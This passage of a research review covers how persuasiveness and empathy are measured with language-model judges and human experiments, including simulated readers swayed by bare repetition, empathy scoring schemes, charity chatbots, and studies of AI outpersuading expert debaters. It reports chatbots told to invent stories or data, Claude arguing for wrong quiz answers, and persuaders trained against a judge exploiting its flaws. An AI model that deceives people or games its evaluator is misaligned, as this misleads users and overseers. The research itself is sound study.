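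Most of the difference probably comes from the judge having the poster's own responses in this test, along with instructions to assess the effect by analysing them. A poster who writes "fair enough, I hadn't thought of that" has more or less stated the result. Recognizing such a reply is useful for labelling finished conversations, but it doesn't require predicting which arguments will work. When the researchers replaced the poster's last message with one written by a simulated poster, the figure fell to 66.9, or 60.5 if the simulation had no information about the poster's personality.

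They also had five people hold 50 conversations with a model persuader, and ran matching conversations with simulated versions of those people. The average effect scores were close, at 4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations, but the correlation between matched conversations was only about 0.45. The same model judge scored both sets, so the comparison includes no direct measure of anyone's opinion, even for the conversations with real people.

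Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained a small model to persuade other models, using the persuadee's stated opinion as the reward. To check that this opinion was meaningful, they asked people to infer the persuadee's opinion from 100 conversations, 20 for each point on a five-point scale of agreement. The readers' answers matched the stated opinion 78% of the time. Chance agreement with five equally common answers is 20%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.725.

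That kappa is four times the best one in the ChangeMyView comparison, but both parties to these conversations were models, so it shows only that people can tell from the dialogue what opinion the simulated reader will report. A person might not have reacted to the arguments in the same way, since even the simulated readers differed a great deal. On ChangeMyView topics, GPT-4o shifted one simulated reader's agreement by 3 points out of 100 and another's by 24.

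### Simulated readers and bare repetition

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated readers more directly. In one test, a persuader designed to be unconvincing only repeated a sentence of the form "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. An ordinary model prompted to play the reader changed its belief more in response to this than to real arguments from GPT-5. On internet censorship, for instance, the simulated reader's belief stayed at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 after GPT-5's arguments, but rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after the repeated sentence.

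This also affected the rankings. With the ordinary simulated reader, the repeated sentence came second among six persuaders, ahead of four leading models. It came first when the reader's instructions also described how its beliefs were connected. Moore and colleagues then built a reader that stores probabilities for a few linked beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. With that reader, the repeated sentence came last. These tests involved no human readers, so they don't measure how people would respond to the repeated sentence, but it seems very unlikely that people would find it more persuasive than nearly every leading model.

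A model judge can also be swayed by the rhetoric it is grading. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can be persuaded, some more easily than others.

The rule-based reader looks like an improvement, but the evidence that it resembles people is mixed. A model judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulated reader. This test is a little circular because it uses one unvalidated model to validate another. Moore and colleagues also compared each simulated reader's belief changes with those of real people who started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the rule-based reader and 0.145 for both prompted ones. That difference is too small to show which is more accurate, and the comparison covered only one proposition.

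### What a judge has to predict

Before using a language model judge's score as a measure of persuasiveness, researchers need to compare it with the messages' effects on people. The most convincing comparison is with treatment effects from randomized experiments that test many messages on the same outcome. Researchers should give the judge only the persuader's text, not the reader's response, and use messages newer than the judge's training data. The score should also predict the effects better than simple baselines such as message length or a few people's guesses.

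A language model judge's score can stand in only for the outcome measured in the experiments used to test it. A judge that predicts which argument people prefer can replace a preference survey, but can't be assumed to predict changes of opinion. Similarly, a judge that predicts changes of opinion can't be assumed to predict signatures, because the two didn't correspond in the petition experiments.

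This kind of validation requires many readers. Suppose one charity appeal gets 45% of readers to give and another gets 42%. An experiment needs roughly 4,300 readers for each appeal to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With far fewer, the measured effects would be mostly noise, and even an excellent judge's scores would correlate poorly with them.

A judge that passes validation may also stop working once developers use its score to train a persuader. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including any similar trick to the repeated sentence that validation missed. Developers therefore need to test the trained persuader's messages separately on people.

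## Scoring empathy and testing whether it leads to giving

Researchers use model judges to score empathy as well as persuasiveness. A judge of persuasiveness has to predict how the person being persuaded will react. For empathy, it is less clear whose opinion counts, because the word has at least three meanings.

Empathy can be a trait, meaning a person's general tendency to understand and share other people's feelings. Psychologists usually measure this trait with a questionnaire. Genç and colleagues used a short version of one, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, in their work on charity chatbots. It measures how readily people take someone else's point of view, identify with fictional characters, feel concern for people in trouble and become distressed themselves.

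Empathic communication is language that acknowledges another person's feelings and is meant to make them feel understood, whatever the writer feels. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) study only empathic communication, not empathy as a trait, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have that trait.

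Feeling understood happens to the person who receives the reply, and that person's own report is the most direct evidence of it.

A nurse who cares a great deal about a patient may write only "Take the tablets with food", while a chatbot can write "That sounds exhausting" whether or not it feels anything. The patient might feel understood by both or by neither. People often seem to feel more empathy than they express. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but systematically fail to express it. Participants practised by exchanging messages for four minutes with a model that played someone in need of support. Personal feedback from a model coach improved their empathic communication more than two short instructional videos did.

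### Four scoring schemes

There is no agreed way to score empathic communication. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared four schemes, each with its own set of English conversations.

| Scheme | Conversations | What raters score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers chat about a situation that fits an assigned emotion | Understanding of the person's feelings; relevance; fluency | 1–5 |
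| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | Emotional reactions; interpretations; explorations | 0–2 |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a stranger's account of a personal situation | How far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support; practical advice; effort | 1–7 |
| Lend an Ear | People support a chat partner, played by a model, who has a problem at work | Validating emotions; encouraging elaboration; demonstrating understanding; unsolicited advice; shifting the focus to oneself; dismissing emotions | 1–5 |

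Only one of the three questions in Empathetic Dialogues is about empathy, so a cold reply can still score 5 for both relevance and fluency. For most of the Perceived Empathy questions, an outsider guesses how the recipient would feel, rather than the recipient reporting it. The nine scores also provide much less information than nine independent measures would, because when the experts in the comparison thought a reply would make someone feel validated, they usually thought it would make the person feel affirmed and seen too.

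Half of the Lend an Ear questions are about faults, including unsolicited advice, whereas Perceived Empathy treats practical advice as a form of support. Saying "You should talk to your manager" could therefore count against a reply under Lend an Ear but raise its score under Perceived Empathy.

### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced EPITOME, a framework developed with clinical psychologists for scoring empathy in written support between strangers. Each reply gets 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each of three components.

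Suppose someone writes on a forum that their sister hasn't spoken to them since their mother's funeral, and that they don't know why. Here is an invented reply:

> I feel really sad for you. I understand how you feel. Is there anyone you could talk to?

Emotional reactions are expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" would be a weak one because it implies concern without naming a feeling. The invented reply names sadness, so it scores 2.

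Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the person is going through. "I understand how you feel" scores only 1, because it mentions understanding without saying what the writer understands. *Can AI Relate* (2024), in which clinicians scored replies this way, gives "This must be terrifying" as an example of a strong interpretation. Describing a similar experience of one's own also counts as strong.

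Explorations are attempts to find out about feelings and experiences that the post doesn't mention. The reply asks a question, but the experts in the 2025 comparison gave a score of 1 to a very similar one, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" They considered it superficial and noted that it left the work of support to the person or their friends. The invented question deserves a 1 for the same reason.

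The scores are therefore 2, 1 and 1. Replacing the second sentence with "It must hurt to be shut out by your own sister" would raise the interpretations score to 2. Asking about a particular feeling, such as "Are you afraid that she blames you for something?", would probably raise the explorations score to 2. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) gives a similar question, "Are you feeling alone right now?", as an example of exploring.

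One limit of EPITOME is that it has no negative scores, so "You should be over it by now" gets three zeros, the same as "The forum rules are at the top of the page". Lend an Ear would separate them because it measures whether a reply dismisses emotions. A rater also has to check that the reply suits the post, because "This must be terrifying" is a strange response to a mild annoyance. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to ignore the other speaker's words when scoring empathy.

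Some messages don't call for empathy. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) adapts EPITOME to decide whether a patient's question needs emotional acknowledgment or an expression of understanding before anyone answers it. It drops explorations, which matter more in a longer exchange. Checking whether empathy is needed is sensible, because a judge that always rewards sympathy would reward it even in an answer about pharmacy opening hours.

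### How well judges agree

Kumar and colleagues drew 50 conversations from each of the four sets, 200 in all. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered all 21 questions. Each question applied to the 50 conversations in one set, so each expert gave 1,050 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same. The models' instructions included a description of empathic communication and three example conversations with experts' scores. Most of the crowd ratings came from the original datasets, and one to eleven people rated each conversation.

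The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. On EPITOME's scale, a disagreement between 0 and 2 therefore counts four times as much as one between 0 and 1. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The other two models' ratings were similar to Gemini's.

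The 0.58 comes from comparing individual experts with each other, while the 0.60 comes from comparing Gemini with the median of all three experts. The median is a steadier target than a single expert, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemini is slightly better than an expert. Still, Gemini was clearly much closer to the experts than the crowd was.

Agreement varied a great deal from question to question. In this selection, the figure for experts is the median of the three pairs.

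| Question | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
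| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply shows understanding, which is arguably central to empathy. They had no joint training in the schemes, so these figures probably understate how well trained raters would agree. The figure for fluency may be low only because nearly all the replies are easy to read, which would make the agreement expected by chance high.

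Gemini scored 0.59 for interpretations, compared with 0.29 for the experts, but agreement varied widely between pairs of experts. Two agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median rating tends to follow the two who agree, so Gemini seems to have matched the majority in a disagreement about what the question means. Its score can't show that the majority's reading is correct.

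The figure for dismissing emotions is more worrying. The experts agreed with each other moderately well, but Gemini's kappa with them was only 0.17. A company monitoring a companion chatbot would presumably care about dismissive replies more than almost anything else on the list. When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) described models as judging empathy almost as well as experts, which is a fair description of the average but obscures this exception.

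### Experts, crowds and the person in trouble

Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong interpretations in half of the EPITOME conversations, while the experts found them in a fifth. The two groups also read some replies in opposite ways. The experts considered "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

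For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had shared their troubles also rated the replies they received. The crowdworkers' median kappa with these people was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. Experts, and models that imitate them, therefore seem to be a worse guide than crowdworkers to whether someone felt understood.

Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be an artefact, because crowdworkers and people seeking support may both give high ratings to be nice. That can explain part of the gap, since the experts' lower average ratings reduce their weighted kappa. It doesn't easily explain all of it, because unrelated sets of ratings have a kappa of about zero, however high the ratings are. The crowd must therefore have picked up something about which replies people liked. Still, a kappa of 0.33 is low, and nobody in this comparison predicted the recipients' feelings well.

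In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, lay participants reliably judged that replies following the usual principles of empathic communication expressed more empathy. Comparing replies is probably easier than scoring them, as it is with persuasive language.

People can also like a reply that does them no good. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) notes that ratings of empathy or helpfulness don't directly assess specific behaviours such as endorsement (agreeing with a user's one-sided account of a quarrel, for example). The study uses models to label these behaviours, checks the labels against those of clinically trained annotators, and then tests whether ordinary raters notice the behaviours too. It records the presence of a behaviour separately from its severity, which distinguishes raters who missed an endorsement from those who saw it and thought it harmless.

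*EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, found mixed results for model judges. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave conversations written by a GPT model between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 on all seven measures, including empathy, but human raters did not give them full marks. For most of the other models, human and model scores correlated moderately or strongly. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure improvement, so the problem matters most when comparing the best models.

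*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier model ratings of clinical empathy as moderately close to human ratings but of limited reliability. Its own judge compares two replies and can rate them as equally empathetic, since forcing a choice between near-identical replies mostly adds noise. This brought its verdicts closer to people's.

A single overall score remains common. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate the empathy of counselling replies from 1 to 5, after comparing five candidate judges with human ratings, which is good practice. But in the 2025 comparison, Gemini's agreement with the experts was among its lowest (0.35) on the nearest equivalent to this score, the one empathy question in Empathetic Dialogues. A single score also can't show whether a reply lost points for giving no sympathy or for asking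 no questions.

### Scoring what the writer felt

Other research tries to infer from a text how much empathy its writer felt. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, used essays that people had written after reading newspaper articles about harm to people or nature. The writers had also rated from 1 to 7 how sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and soft-hearted they felt, and the average of these ratings is their empathy score.

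Although often called crowd labels, these scores are people's reports of their own feelings, unlike the crowd ratings of supportive replies. Nobody else is in a better position to report those feelings, but people in paid online studies sometimes answer carelessly. Hasan and colleagues therefore had a language model read each essay and rate the same six emotions, and they replaced the writer's score with the model's whenever the two differed by more than a set threshold. For example, if a writer's ratings average 6 and the model's ratings are 2, 3, 3, 1, 2 and 1, which average 2, the gap is 4. With a threshold of 3.5, the model's score replaces the writer's.

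The writer in this example may have clicked through the questionnaire without reading it. But the article may also have moved the writer deeply without the essay showing it, in which case the procedure replaces a correct score with a wrong one.

Asking people to inspect the disagreements wouldn't settle which is more common. Suppose readers looked at 20 essays with large gaps and preferred the model's score for 18. Like the model, they would have seen only the essay, so they would tend to make the same mistake about a writer whose feelings didn't show. The sample is also small, and careless answers are likely to be concentrated among the largest gaps, so we could learn little about ordinary essays from the result.

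Better evidence for the method comes from Hasan and colleagues' test data, in which they left the writers' own scores unchanged. A small model trained on the partly replaced scores predicted the test scores better than one trained on the original scores, reaching a correlation of 0.648. The replacements therefore seem to have removed more error than they added. That correlation still leaves about 58% of the variation in people's reported feelings unexplained, which is far too much for judging an individual writer.

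### Why empathy might lead to giving

A charity appeal relies on a potential donor's empathy for whoever needs help. This is often called situational empathy because it is a response to a particular case rather than a personality trait. Genç and colleagues measured it with four questions about whether people understood the cause, could relate to it emotionally and sympathized with it.

The psychological claim is that empathic concern, a feeling of sympathy for someone in need, makes people want to help that person. For empathetic wording to raise donations in this way, it has to increase the donor's empathy, and that increase has to lead to a larger gift. A chatbot that is very understanding towards the donor doesn't necessarily do either.

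*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) reports some evidence that telling an appeal's story in the first or the third person affected how much empathy the audience felt, which in turn predicted their intention to donate. The difference disappeared when it was unclear who was asking for help. However, people who intend to donate may not do so, and this kind of analysis can't fully establish that empathy raises even the intention, because researchers can assign people a story but not a level of empathy.

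Negative-state relief is a rival to empathic concern as an explanation for why emotional appeals work. It holds that a sad appeal puts people in a bad mood and they give to feel better. If their mood improves for an unrelated reason before they decide, they would then have less reason to give, whereas empathic concern should still lead them to give because the need hasn't changed.

Pleasant feelings may also increase giving, even if people feel no more empathy for the beneficiary. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Donors give more when photos and words match in emotional tone* reports that people gave more to conventional charity appeals when the picture and the text had the same emotional tone. They felt more positive about matching appeals even when both parts were sad, and activity in the brain's reward centre predicted larger donations.

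### Two experiments with charity chatbots

In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people talk for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic. Before the conversation, some participants saw a generated image of a polar bear with two cubs, in either a peaceful or an alarming scene, and others saw no image. After the conversation, everyone received €10 in virtual money and decided how much to give.

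People trusted the optimistic chatbot more, felt closer to it and considered it more competent. They gave it €5.42 on average, compared with €4.82 for the pessimistic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −€0.17 to €1.37 for the difference, so the results are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

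Unexpectedly, people gave most when they had seen no image and least when they had seen the alarming one. They also reported more empathy for the cause when they had seen no image. The researchers suggest that people may have felt manipulated by the images or found polar bears a cliché.

Genç and colleagues then estimated how much of the drop in donations was due to lower empathy. Seeing an image lowered reported empathy by 0.25 points, and each additional point of empathy was associated with €1.91 more in donations. Multiplying the two gives about 48 cents, which is close to their own estimate of 47 cents and roughly half of the 97-cent drop in donations caused by the images. They also write in their discussion that the optimistic chatbot increased empathy for the cause, but their results list effects of its tone on trust, closeness and mood, not empathy.

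The 2026 experiment by Genç and colleagues dropped the images and varied the wording more. Its 360 participants each talked with one of eight chatbots, which combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. The emotional chatbots told personal stories full of grief or joy, and the rational ones used statistics. (The instructions told all of them to make up realistic stories or data.)

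Donations did not differ significantly across the eight chatbots or between emotional and rational appeals. If gifts varied about as much as in the 2025 experiment, the margin of error on the comparison between appeals was around 75 cents either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The two styles were also not always easy to tell apart. In a separate check, only 49% of people recognized one of the two pessimistic, rational chatbots as rational, and only 38% recognized the other, perhaps because bad news about wildlife can sound emotional even when it consists of numbers.

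People considered the rational chatbots more competent and, on the whole, less risky than the emotional ones. But reported empathy for the cause did not differ detectably between any of the styles, so the experiment offers no evidence for even the first step of the empathy account.

The results for tone also differed between the two experiments. Optimistic chatbots received slightly more in donations in 2025, while pessimistic ones received slightly more in 2026. Genç and colleagues suggest that attitude may work differently in combination with other traits, and that mood relief could explain the 2026 result. The pessimistic chatbots did lower people's mood. A simpler explanation is that tone has little effect on donations and both differences arose by chance.

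The mood ratings can't show whether mood relief explains the donations, because participants rated their mood after deciding how much to give. In both experiments, people who reported a better mood gave more, by about 52 cents per point. That would be evidence against mood relief if the ratings reflected mood before the decision. But if giving cheers people up, as the mood relief account holds, generous people would be in a better mood by the time they rated it, even if they had started out sadder than everyone else.

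The same problem affects the strongest result in favour of empathy. Each extra point of reported empathy was associated with an extra €1.96 in donations in 2025 and €1.89 in 2026, and in the second study it was the best single predictor of donations. But both studies measured empathy after the donation, so participants had a reason to report as much concern for wildlife as their donation to the wildlife charity implied. People who already loved animals would also report more empathy and give more, whatever the chatbot said.

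The money was virtual too, so donating cost participants nothing, which probably inflated the amounts. This may matter less for comparisons between chatbots, as the researchers argue, but it leaves open whether sympathy for an invented charity would lead people to donate their own money.

Even if the whole association were causal, wording would have to raise empathy by about half a point to bring in one more euro (1/1.89 ≈ 0.53). A proper test of whether empathy leads to giving would need donations of real money and an appeal that reliably raises empathy by that much. It would also need to measure empathy before the decision in a random half of the participants, to check whether the question itself changes what people give.

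## Measuring changes of opinion

People may rate a message as convincing without changing their minds, either because they already agreed with it or because they are too firmly opposed for a good argument to move them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against opinions that participants held. One participant did not change their mind but said, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid."

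People's existing opinions also affect their ratings. For example, smokers who are trying to quit may rate anti-smoking messages as more effective than other smokers do, according to the National Communication Association. Such opinions may account for some of the .41 correlation between ratings and attitudes in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*.

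Ratings are also a poor guide to which of two messages is more effective. Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects, the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding out whether a message changes opinions therefore requires measuring opinions directly.

### Anthropic's protocol

An early method for measuring changes of opinion appeared in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated the claim again. The argument's score was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers.

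The 56 claims covered both sides of 28 topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration, on which Anthropic expected few people to have firm views. Three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. The models wrote theirs under four prompts, one of which allowed them to make up facts. Human arguments scored highest on average, but not significantly higher than those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. Most readers either kept the same rating or raised it by one point.

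As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and participants' ratings barely changed. This suggests that they weren't answering at random, but it isn't a good control for the main experiment. People are sure about the freezing point of water, so they have little reason to change their answer, whereas someone with no settled view on space ethics might easily answer differently the second time. Some of the measured shift may therefore have had nothing to do with the arguments. The comparison between human and model arguments is more reliable, because readers of both had the same other reasons to change their ratings.

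### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was a much larger study, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

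Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved participants' opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. A conversation contains more argument than a 200-word message, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the interaction itself. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that interacting with the AI was much more persuasive than reading a single generic message.

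The main experiments varied the models and their instructions. The average effects were mostly between 7 and 12 pp, and these changes added to them:

| Change | Extra effect on opinion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Further training to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
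| Choosing the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were generally more persuasive. But among models that had received their later training from commercial developers, size had no reliable relation to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 percentage points in persuasiveness. By the general trend, a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points.

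To choose between replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's belief. At every turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. This made a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model is a model judge with an advantage over those in the ChangeMyView comparison, because it learned from people's recorded changes of belief. Choosing replies by its scores also changed people's beliefs more in a randomized experiment, a test that few model judges have passed. It had a smaller effect on commercial models, perhaps because their replies were more alike and left it less to choose from.

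Two strategies with a good reputation among campaigners, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than a basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, while deep canvassing relies on listening without judgment and sharing personal experiences. The results reflect how well these models carried out the strategies, and skilled people might do better with them.

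Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings at 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.1 percentage points among people who had initially disagreed.

### How much personalisation adds

Personalisation added little to the models' persuasiveness in the levers study, although many people have worried that a model could use personal information to find the argument that works best on each individual. The study tested three methods. In the first, the model received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers used these details, along with facts such as age, gender and party, to train the model further or to choose between its replies. None of the methods added more than 1 pp. The average gain was 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect without personalisation.

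Personalisation helps only to the extent that different people respond best to different arguments. If the same argument for a sugar tax is the strongest for nearly everybody, knowing someone's age and party helps little. The small gain therefore suggests that people differ less in what persuades them than microtargeting assumes, at least in ways these models could detect and exploit.

Earlier evidence had suggested otherwise. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent. The comparisons with human debaters involved about 300 people each, far too few to measure a gain as small as half a point. If final ratings have an SD of 25 points, detecting a difference of 0.43 pp takes roughly 53,000 people per group, though adjusting for participants'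 initial opinions reduces this considerably.

A model could also use information that people don't know they are giving. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. In two of them, the model received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

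Before participants knew that the chatbot had access to the signals, this access raised its perceived persuasiveness from 2.33 to 3.75 out of 7. Across all four conversations, access was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on another 7-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with access and 26% of those without.

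This would be a far larger gain than any in the levers study, but the evidence is much weaker. The sample was tiny, and the interval for the shift in opinion almost reaches zero. The model received extra instructions along with the signals. In a preliminary test, judges nearly always recognized an emotional adaptation when the model had both, but seldom when it had only the instructions, so the signals affected its replies. But random numbers labelled as heart rate might have had the same effect. The replies with sensing contained fewer questions, and that more assertive style could itself have persuaded people. Giving some participants' chatbots another person's readings would show whether the signals themselves mattered.

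In this experiment too, perceived persuasiveness did not match opinion change. It fell sharply once participants knew about the sensing, but their opinions moved about as much as before. The sample was too small to rule out a modest drop in opinion change, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so something else about the later conversations may have lowered the ratings.

### Models against paid persuaders

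A treatment effect shows that a model can persuade people, but not whether it persuades them better than a person would. A fair comparison requires human persuaders who are trying hard. In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to steer them to a particular answer over chat. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

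Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. These are not treatment effects, because people would have given many of those answers anyway. A group who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, which provides the comparison:

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer (pp) | Change when arguing for the wrong answer (pp) |
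|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest on the first question, at about 13 percentage points. Its compliance rate then fell by about one point with each further question, while theirs stayed level. The fall occurred mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants who had seen through one of its false arguments followed it less often afterwards, so an experiment with a single question would have overstated its lead in a longer exchange.

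In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3's overall compliance rate was not significantly different from that of the human persuaders in the first experiment. It did better than the humans at arguing for wrong answers. Comparing people recruited for different experiments is less reliable than comparing randomized groups, but the result is a reason not to treat "AI" as a single persuader.

These human persuaders were ordinary participants in online studies, and they wrote about 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70. Hackenburg and colleagues made a much more demanding comparison by testing models against experts, in the same work as the £1 donation experiment. The first three studies measured opinions on ten UK policies, using text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. They used several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the kind of information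 prompt that had worked best in the levers study. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a model.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
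| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds to change strangers' opinions. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best performers in each skilled group won up to £1,000. All four leads are statistically clear, with intervals of about ±1.5 percentage points.

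There was little sign that the group averages hid a few exceptional persuaders. The best individual estimate was 9.9 percentage points, compared with about 13.9 for AI in the same analysis. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability well, so the analysis pulls individual estimates towards the group average. Better evidence is that persuaders within each group seem to have differed very little in ability. Given the estimated spread, fewer than one in a thousand new persuaders from any group would beat AI.

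People's choice of strategy doesn't explain the gap either. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 percentage points.

In Study 2, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they were an estimated 1.0 percentage points more persuasive (interval −0.5 to 2.5), but the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

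The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The chat platform may have exaggerated the normal difference in speed, because it blocked pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared answers.

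### The claim-density account

To explain why writing more would help, Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Denmark introduced this policy in 2012" counts as a claim, whether or not it is true, but "it's only fair" doesn't.

The argument is that models write faster than people, so they fit more words and therefore more claims into a conversation, and that people's opinions change more when a persuader makes more claims. Models make about 37 claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 under the limits.

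The main evidence for the last step is a comparison of 13 groups of conversations from Studies 1 and 2, each with a different type of human persuader or version of AI. The researchers plotted each group's average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, against its average effect on opinion. A straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.89, so the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in average effect between groups. Because the scale is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of claims corresponds to about the same increase in effect.

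Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this account. The limits lowered ratings by about 12 points out of 100 for the strength of the AI's arguments and how much participants had learned, and by about half as much for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the difference between AI and people was no longer statistically significant.

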